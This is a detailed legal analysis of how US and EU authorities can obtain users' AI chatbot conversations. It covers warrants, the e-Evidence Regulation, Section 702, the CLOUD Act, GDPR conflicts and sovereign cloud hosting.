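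A court that follows *Chatrie*'s reasoning will probably require a warrant for the text of chats. Names, payment details and IP addresses have weaker protection because they resemble the records in *Miller* and *Smith*. The protection for classifier scores is less clear. Users never see the scores and can't call them a personal journal, but *Carpenter* protected cell-tower records that customers never saw either. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel thought agents and plug-ins could weaken a privacy claim because more companies may have access to the data.

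Even where police normally need a warrant, they can act without one in an emergency. When police rely on a warrant in good faith, prosecutors can often use the evidence even if a court later finds the warrant invalid. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge thought the geofence warrant was plainly unconstitutional but still admitted the evidence.

### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the appeals court, which must consider whether police had probable cause for each stage of the search and whether the warrant described each stage specifically enough. The answer will matter a great deal for reverse-prompt warrants.

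The police in *Chatrie* received anonymous data on 19 users near the credit union, then more detailed data on nine of them, and finally three names. The officers chose whom to keep at each stage, and the warrant contained almost no instructions for choosing. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held at least the later two stages unconstitutional. She noted that the officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted.

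Suppose a poisoner used an unusual toxin, and police ask OpenAI for everyone who asked ChatGPT about it in the month before the death. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had done so, the list would contain 800 people, nearly all of them students, novelists, worried parents and the like. Whether police have probable cause depends on what has to be probable. The government argued in *Chatrie* that it needed good reason to believe that Google's database held information that would help solve the crime. The request may well pass that test, since the poisoner is quite likely to be on the list. If police instead need good reason to suspect each person whose data they receive, the request falls far short.

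Finding the 800 might also count as a search of everyone else, because OpenAI would have to scan their conversations too. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are unconstitutional general warrants, in part because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer one. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* supports this reasoning, because he found that a search began when the government compelled Google to rummage through Chatrie's data. The five-justice majority took no position on this question.

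Reverse-prompt warrants seem harder to justify than geofence warrants in some respects. A geofence warrant is limited to people who were near the crime, while a search for a prompt can cover users anywhere. Withholding names at the first stage also protects people less, because the text of a chat can reveal who wrote it. But courts will probably uphold a warrant based on a long, distinctive exchange, like the Homeland Security one. A careful judge could require distinctive text and a short time period, and make police get further approval before they receive any names.

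Pfefferkorn summarises a more basic objection from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, who argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches at all. Courts may have little time to settle this before the practice spreads. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on them until 2026.

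### Why *Heppner* is about something else

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's conversations with Claude weren't privileged. The ruling did not strip chats of all legal protection, though some people read it that way.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work through his possible defences and later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of them when they searched his home. Heppner argued that attorney–client privilege protected the documents. Judge Rakoff disagreed, because Claude isn't a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them and disclose them to the authorities. He also ruled that the documents weren't protected as lawyers' preparation for trial, because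 Heppner had made them on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

A privilege keeps certain communications out of evidence however the government found them, while a warrant rule governs how the government may get them. A diary, for example, isn't privileged, but police normally need a warrant to enter a house and take it. The agents in Heppner's case had a warrant, so Rakoff didn't need to decide whether they could have obtained the chats from Anthropic without one. His remarks on confidentiality could still weaken protection for chats if judges borrow them for Fourth Amendment cases. Judges shouldn't give them much weight there after *Chatrie*, because Google also told its users that it could share their location data with law enforcement, and the Court protected the data anyway.

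### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for something like an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting an order to preserve users' chats in the *New York Times* copyright case. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Congress could create such a privilege. In principle the federal courts could too, as they did for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

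The best argument for a chatbot privilege is fairness. Conversations with a lawyer or therapist are protected, but people who can't afford one and ask a chatbot the same questions create a record that an opponent can read out in court. If fear of disclosure stops people from asking, the privilege would also serve its traditional purpose of encouraging candour.

But the existing privileges cover relationships with professionals who, unlike chatbot providers, can lose their licences for betraying a client. People also use the same chatbot for recipes, homework, legal trouble and occasionally to plan a crime, sometimes in one conversation, so courts would have to separate the protected parts from the rest. A privilege would also sometimes shield the provider. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' negligence case, for example, depends on what ChatGPT told the shooter. The Supreme Court has held that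 attorney–client privilege survives the client's death, and if an AI privilege worked the same way, it could keep those logs from the victims' families.

A legal privilege for chats would also be a roundabout way to limit police access. Investigators can seize privileged material along with everything else and have a separate team sort through it, so the user's chats would still leave the provider. A statute that clearly required a warrant and barred companies from volunteering content would limit police access more directly and keep more evidence available to people who need it, though it wouldn't stop an opponent in a lawsuit from asking the user for the chats.

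A narrower privilege for chatbots that people use under the direction of a lawyer or therapist would need much less new law, and Rakoff left open the possibility of something like it. But it would not protect people who turned to a chatbot because they had no lawyer or therapist.

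## What can authorities in the European Union obtain?

Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one EU country has been able to order a company in another to hand over a user's stored data, usually within ten days and often without the company's own government being notified. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, created this power and binds every member state except Denmark. It was written mainly for email, messaging and cloud storage, so whether it covers chatbots depends on how courts interpret its definition of a service provider.

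EU authorities sent 303,289 requests for data to eight large technology companies in 2024, three and a half times as many as in 2018, according to the *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Google and Meta received 82% of those requests, and none of the eight companies mainly sells AI. OpenAI received only about 300 requests worldwide in the second half of 2025.

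### What the two orders cover

A European Production Order requires a provider to hand over data. A European Preservation Order requires it to keep data for 60 days, plus another 30 if necessary, while the authority prepares a demand. Authorities send both directly to an office or representative that the provider must name in the EU. The orders apply only to data the provider holds when the order arrives, so police can't use them to follow a user's future chats. They must also concern a specific crime that has already happened.

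| Data | Examples from a chatbot | Who must approve a production order | Offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name, email address, payment details | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| IP addresses wanted only to identify a user | Address and time of a log-in | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Other traffic data | Times of use, device location | A judge | Maximum sentence of three years or more, or a listed offence |
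| Content data | Prompts, outputs, files | A judge | Maximum sentence of three years or more, or a listed offence |

A prosecutor can approve a preservation order for any of this data and any offence.

The three-year threshold refers to the *maximum* sentence, so even ordinary theft and fraud meet it in Germany, where both carry up to five years. The listed offences count whatever the sentence. They include terrorism and, if the offender used a computer system, hacking, payment fraud and child sexual abuse.

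Traffic data and content get the same protection, so investigators would need a judge's approval to get a safety classifier's self-harm score, whether the score counts as traffic data or content.

However, the Regulation has no common standard of suspicion like the probable cause that a US warrant requires. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the authority must be able to get the same data in a similar domestic case. How well the law protects a user therefore depends on which country is investigating.

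The Regulation might also make it easier to ask who entered a particular prompt. An order normally has to specify a user or an account, unless its only purpose is to identify the user. A prosecutor could try giving OpenAI the text of a distinctive prompt and asking only for the name on the account that entered it. Under a literal reading of the Regulation, this is a request for subscriber data, which doesn't need a judge's approval and can concern any offence. A court might well reject this reading, because the answer would reveal what someone had typed as well as who they were. It would also have to consider whether searching everyone's chats was proportionate.

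Suspects can request these orders too, where national law gives them that right.

### Does a chatbot provider meet the definition?

Article 3(3) of the Regulation lists the covered services. ChatGPT is a good test case. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes it as a chat interface in which an individual submits a request, question or file and gets a response.

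**Clause (a)** covers electronic communications services, such as internet access, email and messaging. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation falls outside the clause because ChatGPT answers the user itself rather than carrying messages between people as a messaging service does.

**Clause (b)** covers domain names and IP addresses, which are irrelevant here.

**Clause (c)(i)** covers other online services that let users communicate with each other. OpenAI's developer forum plainly does this, and the group chats that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in late 2025 probably do too. But neither brings private chats within the Regulation, because Article 2(3) limits orders to data from the services that qualify.

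**Clause (c)(ii)** covers online services that store or otherwise process data on users' behalf, provided that storage is "a defining component" of the service. ChatGPT clearly processes data for its users, but it is harder to say whether storage is a defining component of the service.

The argument against coverage is that people use ChatGPT to get answers rather than to store data. A temporary chat gives much the same answers without appearing in the user's history. Recital 27, in the Regulation's preamble, also excludes legal, architectural, engineering and accounting services that professionals provide online. An online accountant stores clients' files too, but clients pay for the accounting.

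The case for coverage is that storage is a "defining component" of ChatGPT. Recital 27 explains that term as an essential part of the service, which needn't be its main purpose. ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them, stores files in a library, and uses saved memories to shape later answers. It would be a very different product without this storage.

Another passage in the recital seems to help OpenAI because, read literally, it excludes any service whose users can communicate only with the provider. But that reading would also exclude simple cloud storage, and the same recital expressly includes cloud hosting. Recitals also can't override the articles, and Article 3 requires a service to meet only one of the two conditions in clause (c).

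Courts will probably find that the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT is covered. The argument for coverage is weaker for temporary chats, and very weak for a business that uses the API with zero data retention. The same company could therefore have to answer an order about one product but not another.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the EU has also designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under its Digital Services Act. This doesn't settle the question, because the Act uses different definitions, and a search engine needn't store anything for the person searching.

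If OpenAI refused an order, it could argue at the enforcement stage that the Regulation doesn't cover its service. Fines can reach 2% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, but the Regulation provides for them only after the enforcing authority has confirmed that the order is enforceable. OpenAI could therefore probably test whether the definition covers its service without much financial risk.

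### A German prosecutor asks for a user's chats

Suppose a prosecutor in Munich is investigating an investment fraud and has reason to believe that the suspect, who also lives in Munich, used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI provides ChatGPT to the suspect through its Irish company, OpenAI Ireland.

Before August, the prosecutor would normally have needed Irish legal process. In a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI tells authorities outside Ireland to use government-to-government channels such as mutual legal assistance. Germany would ask Ireland for help, and an Irish District Court judge could order OpenAI Ireland to produce the chats. OpenAI reserved the right to answer some foreign orders directly but didn't promise to.

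That route was slow enough that evidence could disappear, although good figures are scarce. Most EU countries can also use a European Investigation Order to ask another country's authorities to gather evidence. Ambos, in a submission to the German parliament, gives the normal time limit for recognising and carrying out such an order as 120 days, and quotes another scholar's view that the inefficiency of these orders is "more an assumption than a proven fact". Ireland had stayed out of this system, but its government has approved plans to join, according to LexBlog's *Establishment of the Criminal Justice International Cooperation Office* (2025).

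If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, the prosecutor can now do the following:

1. The prosecutor sends a preservation order without going to a judge. OpenAI must keep the suspect's existing chats, even if he then deletes them from his account.
2. A German judge considers the production order. Fraud meets the three-year threshold, but the judge must also decide whether the order is necessary and proportionate, and whether German law would allow it in a domestic case.
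3. The prosecutor sends OpenAI a certificate of the order, which gives the account, the type of data, the dates if there is a time limit, and the criminal law involved. It doesn't have to include a summary of the case or the reasons why the order is proportionate.
4. OpenAI sends the chats straight to Munich within ten days. If someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, it has eight hours.
5. The German authorities tell the suspect, unless they have legal grounds to delay or withhold notice.

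Ireland plays no part in this. The Regulation normally requires an investigating authority seeking content to notify the provider's host country, but not if the authority reasonably believes that the crime took place in its own country and the user lives there. Most everyday cases probably meet both conditions. OpenAI may then be the only party outside Germany to see the order, and it won't have the information needed to judge whether the order is proportionate.

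According to the Irish Examiner's *New laws to help courts in other EU states order 'e-evidence'*, an Irish parliamentary committee warned that the Irish implementing law lacked transparency and safeguards. The newspaper also wrote that foreign authorities could get data "without the need for a court order". For content, this is true only in the sense that no *Irish* court order is needed, since a judge in the investigating country must still give approval.

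### If the user lives somewhere else

If the suspect lives in Vienna, the prosecutor must send the order to the Irish authorities at the same time as OpenAI. OpenAI preserves the chats and waits while Ireland has up to ten days to object. Ireland can refuse on four grounds:

- Irish rules on legal privilege, immunity or press freedom protect the data.
- Exceptionally, there is specific evidence that the order would cause a manifest breach of a fundamental right.
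- The order would breach the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence.
- The conduct isn't a crime in Ireland, unless it belongs to a list of offence types and carries a maximum of at least three years in Germany.

In an emergency, OpenAI must send the chats within eight hours, but Ireland has 96 hours to object. If Ireland objects, Germany may have to delete chats that its investigators have already read.

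Austria has no role, which is odd because the suspect lives there. The country where the provider has its office reviews the order, and for much of the technology industry that is Ireland. In *International Cooperation on Electronic Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a briefing for the Irish parliament, McLaughlin (2026) identified the large number of providers based there as a main reason for the new law. A single Irish office will therefore review orders about people all over Europe, most of whom have no connection with Ireland.

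### What changes for users

The new system gives users' names and payment details less protection. OpenAI Ireland's policy requires a judicially authorised order before the company discloses any data, even a name, to Irish authorities. Under the Regulation, a prosecutor in another country can get a user's name and payment details without a judge's approval.

Users may also lose the advance notice that OpenAI normally gives. The Regulation makes the investigating authority responsible for notifying users and requires the provider to keep the order confidential. Users will usually find out after OpenAI has sent the chats, if they find out at all. They can challenge the order in the investigating country's courts, but by then the police will have read the conversations.

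Business accounts get some extra protection. An order should normally go to the organisation that decides how the data is used, such as the employer, instead of the AI company that processes it. The authority can go to the AI company if it can't identify the organisation or if approaching the organisation might harm the investigation. Authorities also face limits on seeking privileged material from a service that a lawyer or other protected professional uses for work. These limits don't cover people who ask ChatGPT for legal advice themselves.

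A provider can also object that compliance would break the law of a country outside the EU. While a court in the investigating country reviews the objection, the provider must preserve the data but doesn't have to hand it over. The conflicting law will usually be that of the United States, according to a Bundestag paper. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* warns that some providers will face EU orders for content that US law restricts them from giving to foreign authorities. Whether chatbot providers face this conflict depends partly on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. If it doesn't, OpenAI would lose one of its better reasons for refusing a European order.

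How well this works in practice is still unclear. The Oireachtas passed Ireland's implementing law, the *Criminal Justice (International Cooperation on Electronic Evidence and Other Matters) Act 2026*, only a month before the start date. On that date, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. Judges may also need time, since 46% of European judges didn't know the specifics of the new rules in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Electronic evidence an essential element in criminal investigations*. Their knowledge matters because a judge is the main safeguard when Ireland isn't notified.

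The Regulation should at least produce better statistics. Member states must count orders by type of data and by addressee, and send the Commission their first figures by 31 March 2027. If the published figures include company names, they will show how often European authorities use these orders to get AI conversations.

### Can a government make providers keep everyone's chats?

A production order is useless if the provider lawfully deleted the data before receiving the order. Governments have tried to prevent this by requiring companies to keep telephone and internet records, but the EU Court of Justice has repeatedly limited such laws.

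In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The directive covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that national governments couldn't impose general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime. In 2022, in a case arising from an Irish murder conviction, it held that this rule applies even to the most serious crimes.

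The Court allows some exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security, subject to independent review. It also accepted retention aimed at particular people or places, and general retention of IP addresses for a limited period to fight serious crime. A 2024 ruling went further and allowed general retention of IP addresses to investigate ordinary offences, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from data that would reveal details of people's private lives.

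Most of these cases concerned telecoms companies, but the 2020 judgment also rejected a general duty on hosting services to retain personal data. A law that made OpenAI keep every European's chats would be even harder to defend, because chat logs record what people said as well as when and where they said it.

The rulings don't give chatbot users much protection in practice, because they limit what a state can force a company to keep, and OpenAI and its competitors already keep most chats for their own reasons. EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but providers have a reason to keep old chats if users want to return to them. The Regulation doesn't add a general duty to retain data.

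The EU has had no common retention law since 2014, and national laws remain unsettled. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a law firm's guide, notes that Ireland still relies on a 2022 law passed as a temporary fix. In June 2025, the European Commission published a roadmap for police access to data, with plans to assess whether new EU retention rules are needed, improve cross-border interception, and study ways for police to access encrypted data. Any new retention law would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and would have to comply with the Court's rulings. For chatbots, the most important choice would be whether to extend retention duties beyond telecoms and messaging companies.

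### The AI Act's logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events that help people spot risks and check how the system is working. These logs aren't chat histories. High-risk systems include AI for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping police evaluate evidence, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

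Under Article 19, the company that provides the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the system, such as a bank or an employer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Regulators can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. These articles give police no general right to the logs, but police could seek them under their ordinary powers, as they would any other business record.

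The AI Act doesn't require OpenAI to log a ChatGPT conversation about chest pain, because ChatGPT isn't a high-risk system when used this way. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which power chatbots, don't require it either. If an employer used the same model to rank job applicants, the logging duties could apply to that system. Article 12 would then require a record of relevant events, which needn't include the full text of every prompt.

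These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, nobody would have to keep these logs yet.

### Intelligence services

The Regulation applies only to criminal proceedings. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the rules for intelligence services differ widely. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government makes a company retain or hand over data for security purposes. But no EU-wide rule requires a judge to approve these demands, as a judge must for a production order for content.

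In France, for example, the intelligence services can get connection data, such as IP addresses and log-in times, from telecoms operators and hosting companies with the prime minister's authorisation. An independent commission gives its opinion first. The country's highest administrative court has to rule only if the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, normally before the services can act. Using this power against a chatbot provider would depend on whether the provider counts as a hosting company under French law, much as the e-Evidence Regulation's application depends on whether storage is a defining part of the service.

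## Can US agencies reach users abroad, and does EU law stop them?

US agencies can obtain the chats of most people who use an American chatbot, wherever those people live and wherever the company stores the chats. EU law can make it illegal for the company to hand them over, but it can't stop a US judge from ordering the company to do so. Europeans are better protected if the company holding their chats is beyond the reach of US courts or can't read the chats.

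### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't reach Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress reversed that result in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act added a section to the Stored Communications Act that requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States (PolicyRisk, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*).

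The CLOUD Act didn't change what investigators must show. If the FBI needs a warrant for an American's chats, it also needs one for the chats of a user in Vienna, and a US judge must find probable cause.

But foreigners get this protection mainly from the statute, not the Constitution. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents, so *Chatrie* may do little for someone in Vienna. The unsettled question of whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots therefore matters more to foreigners than to Americans. If it doesn't, foreign users could lose the warrant requirement. The CLOUD Act's rule on foreign storage wouldn't apply to chatbots either, but keeping the data abroad still wouldn't protect users much, because US courts have long enforced ordinary subpoenas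 for records that a company controls abroad.

The important word is "control", which courts usually take to mean a legal right to obtain the data, though some accept a practical ability to get it.

**European data residency**, an option to keep a customer's data on servers in Europe, does not by itself put that data beyond the reach of US agencies, because an American company that can retrieve a chat from Frankfurt still controls it.

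OpenAI's Irish subsidiary complicates US access a little. OpenAI generally expects foreign authorities, including the FBI, to use Irish legal process for European users' chats. This is only a company policy, and prosecutors could instead serve the US parent and argue that it controls the Irish company's data. They would probably succeed if engineers in San Francisco can retrieve the chats. Even if the engineers can't, a parent can usually tell a wholly owned subsidiary what to do.

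US agencies may be able to get a European company's chat logs through its American cloud host, even if the company does no business in the US. If a firm in Lyon runs a chatbot on machines it rents from Amazon in Frankfurt, US prosecutors may have no power over the firm, but they do have power over Amazon, which stores the chats. Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to approach a business customer before its cloud host where practical, but this is least practical when the customer is a foreign company that can ignore a US warrant.

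### Section 702

A warrant requires evidence of a crime. Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives three conditions for choosing a target:

- The target isn't a US person, a term that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents.
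- The agency reasonably believes that the target is outside the United States.
- The agency expects the target to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information.

Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US defence or foreign affairs, so a target needn't be suspected of wrongdoing. For example, a trade official in Vienna might use ChatGPT to draft her government's response to US tariffs. She has committed no crime, so the FBI couldn't get a warrant for her chats, but she meets all three conditions. If Section 702 covers OpenAI, the National Security Agency (NSA) could select the email address on her account and direct the company to supply her conversations. Unlike a European production order, the directive could cover chats she hasn't had yet.

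No judge would review the decision to target her. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence the government wants, and its procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. Approved subjects include foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The agencies then pick the individual targets and send directives to companies. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. By comparison, ODNI counted 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require the court to find probable cause for each one.

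The official would almost certainly never find out. The government must notify people before using Section 702 information against them in court, but it gave no such notice in any criminal case from 2023 to 2025.

Section 702 seems poorly suited to finding everyone who typed a particular prompt. An agency has to start with an identifier that a particular target uses, and the law doesn't permit bulk collection. Since 2024 it has also barred agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target.

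### Are AI companies covered?

Section 702 directives can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the original definition included telecoms carriers, the two kinds of provider covered by the Stored Communications Act, and other communications companies with access to people's messages. An AI company could have raised the same doubts about this definition as about the Stored Communications Act.

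In April 2024, Congress extended US surveillance law to any other service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The only exceptions are hotels and other public accommodation, dwellings, community facilities and places that serve food. The government reportedly wanted the change because the surveillance court had ruled that a data centre company wasn't covered. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) objected that the new wording covers a "dizzying range" of American businesses.

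An AI company that runs servers that hold prompts easily fits this wording, as does a company that only rents out the machines. US courts already treat data sent to websites as communications, so the company would have a weak argument that prompts aren't communications. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed receiving a Section 702 directive, and the ranges they report all start at zero.

Storing data in Europe might matter more under Section 702 than it does for a warrant, because Section 702 has no equivalent of the CLOUD Act's rule on data abroad, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as collecting from domestic communications systems. The government could still argue that a US company can retrieve the data from inside the United States. The FISA court's orders are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it has accepted that argument.

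### What Congress did in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Five-year and 18-month renewals failed in the House, so Congress extended the law to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate declined to take it up. Congress instead extended the law again, to 12 June. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reported that the House rejected another extension on 11 June. The law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

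Collection continues anyway because the surveillance court approved a new one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey them and remain protected from customers' lawsuits when they do. The court can hold a company in contempt for refusing. The current authority runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

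If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally have to persuade the court that each target is a foreign power or its agent. This would be a large change for people abroad, because the court would have to consider each case individually. But two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Supporters of Section 702 also hope to renew it through the annual defence bill, though that was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

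Most of the argument in Congress is about Americans. When an American emails a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search for it later without a warrant. Privacy advocates want to require a warrant for these searches, but that reform would protect only US persons, so it would not help the trade official in Vienna.

### National Security Letters

The FBI can also send a National Security Letter, an administrative subpoena that needs no judge's approval. The information requested must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or espionage. From 2023 to 2025, the FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 letters a year to banks and credit agencies as well as communications companies.

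Investigators can't use these letters to obtain prompts, outputs or files, but they can use the name on an account to decide whether to seek the chats by other means. The FBI can usually attach a gag order to a letter.

### What EU law forbids

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A US warrant served directly on a company doesn't meet that condition.

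Article 48 still allows companies to send data abroad on the GDPR's other grounds. One exception allows a transfer that is necessary for important reasons of public interest, if EU or member state law recognises that interest. Another allows a transfer needed to protect someone's life when that person can't consent. European data protection authorities read these exceptions narrowly, and in 2019 they advised that a CLOUD Act warrant alone generally isn't a lawful reason to disclose data. A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

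The EU also restricts the routine transfer of Europeans' data to the United States, even when no agency has asked for it. The EU Court of Justice struck down one transfer arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, both in cases started by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. In the second judgment, *Schrems II*, the Court found that Section 702 didn't limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent body.

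President Biden responded with an executive order in October 2022. It requires US agencies to limit their surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and it led to a new Data Protection Review Court. The European Commission accepted these changes in July 2023 and approved the current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

If the official in Vienna suspects that the NSA has her chats, she can complain to the Austrian data protection authority without having to prove it. A US intelligence official first investigates her complaint. She can then appeal to the review court, where three judges consider the case and a special advocate represents her interests. The court can order an agency to delete data, but it will tell her only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which, so she still won't know whether anyone read the chats.

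The court also sits inside the US Justice Department. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems chairs, points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the court's independence depends on an executive order that the president can change at any time.

### The challenge to the framework

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court wasn't independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court rejected the whole claim on 3 September 2025. It ruled on the substance without deciding whether Latombe had the right to sue, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* notes.

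The judgment is less reassuring than it sounds because the court appears to have considered US law only as it stood in July 2023, according to The National Law Review. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which was supposed to help monitor the new safeguards, leaving it without a quorum.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. On 19 November 2026 the case was still pending, and the framework remained in force with more than 3,700 participating organisations (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

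Schrems is preparing another challenge, based partly on *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 decision in which the US Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. At the conference Duball covered, a European Commission official said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access. That is true of the ruling itself, but if the president must be able to control executive bodies, it is harder to argue that a review court within the Justice Department is securely independent.

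Annulling the framework would make it harder for companies to send Europeans' data to the United States, but it wouldn't cancel any US directives. Many companies would fall back on standard contractual clauses, which are privacy terms the EU has approved for transfers. If the Court objected to US surveillance itself, though, those contracts would have the same problem, because a contract can't override Section 702.

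### When a company can't obey both laws

Suppose the FBI serves a US provider with a warrant for the chats of a fraud suspect in Vienna. A US court could hold the company in contempt if it refuses, but handing over the chats could breach the GDPR.

The company can ask the FBI to use the legal assistance treaty between the United States and the country concerned. If the FBI refuses, the company can ask the US court to cancel the warrant. The CLOUD Act provides a special procedure for this when disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. The EU opened negotiations in 2019 but has no agreement yet, so the company would have to rely on general principles of respect for foreign law, which US judges weigh against the needs of the investigation. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), a civil case about French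 law, the Supreme Court said that a foreign ban on disclosure doesn't remove a US court's power to order it.

Companies seem to treat the American penalty as the more immediate threat. A US judge can impose daily fines until a company obeys, while a European regulator may never learn of a sealed warrant. No regulator appears to have publicly fined a provider for answering a US criminal warrant, but regulators have punished routine data transfers heavily. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States despite the risk of surveillance.

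The largest conflicts have been resolved by political or technical changes. In the Microsoft case, Congress changed the law, prosecutors got a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the dispute as moot. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks and kept copies of European messages at its American data centre. European regulators found in 2006 that this broke privacy law. SWIFT then rebuilt its network to keep messages within Europe on European servers, and in 2010 the EU and the United States agreed on terms for access. Moving the data worked for SWIFT because it was a European company, but an American AI provider that moved its data to Europe would still control it and could still be ordered to hand it over.

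### Does "sovereign" hosting help?

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services that promise to keep European data under European control. The label covers very different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it changes | What a US demand could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| US company, European data centre | Where the data is | Anything the company can retrieve |
| US company's European subsidiary, with local staff | Who runs the service day to day | Possibly the same data, if the parent can direct the subsidiary |
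| European-owned host with no US business | Which courts can give the host orders | Copies held by US suppliers |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Whether the host can read stored data | Account data, and perhaps text while the model is processing it |

Microsoft has conceded that storing data outside the US offers only limited protection from US government access. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never give the US government data entrusted to it by French public bodies without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but added that this had never happened.

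Who owns the provider matters more. France's strictest cloud security certification, SecNumCloud, limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. This allows services such as S3NS, which runs on Google's technology but is controlled by the French defence company Thales. S3NS still depends partly on Google as a supplier, but it would be much harder to show a US court that Google controls the customers' data.

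European ownership isn't enough to shield data from foreign court orders if the host does business elsewhere. In 2025, an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVH to give Canadian police subscriber data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, even though OVH argued that French law prohibited the disclosure. A US court could apply similar reasoning to a European host with an American branch.

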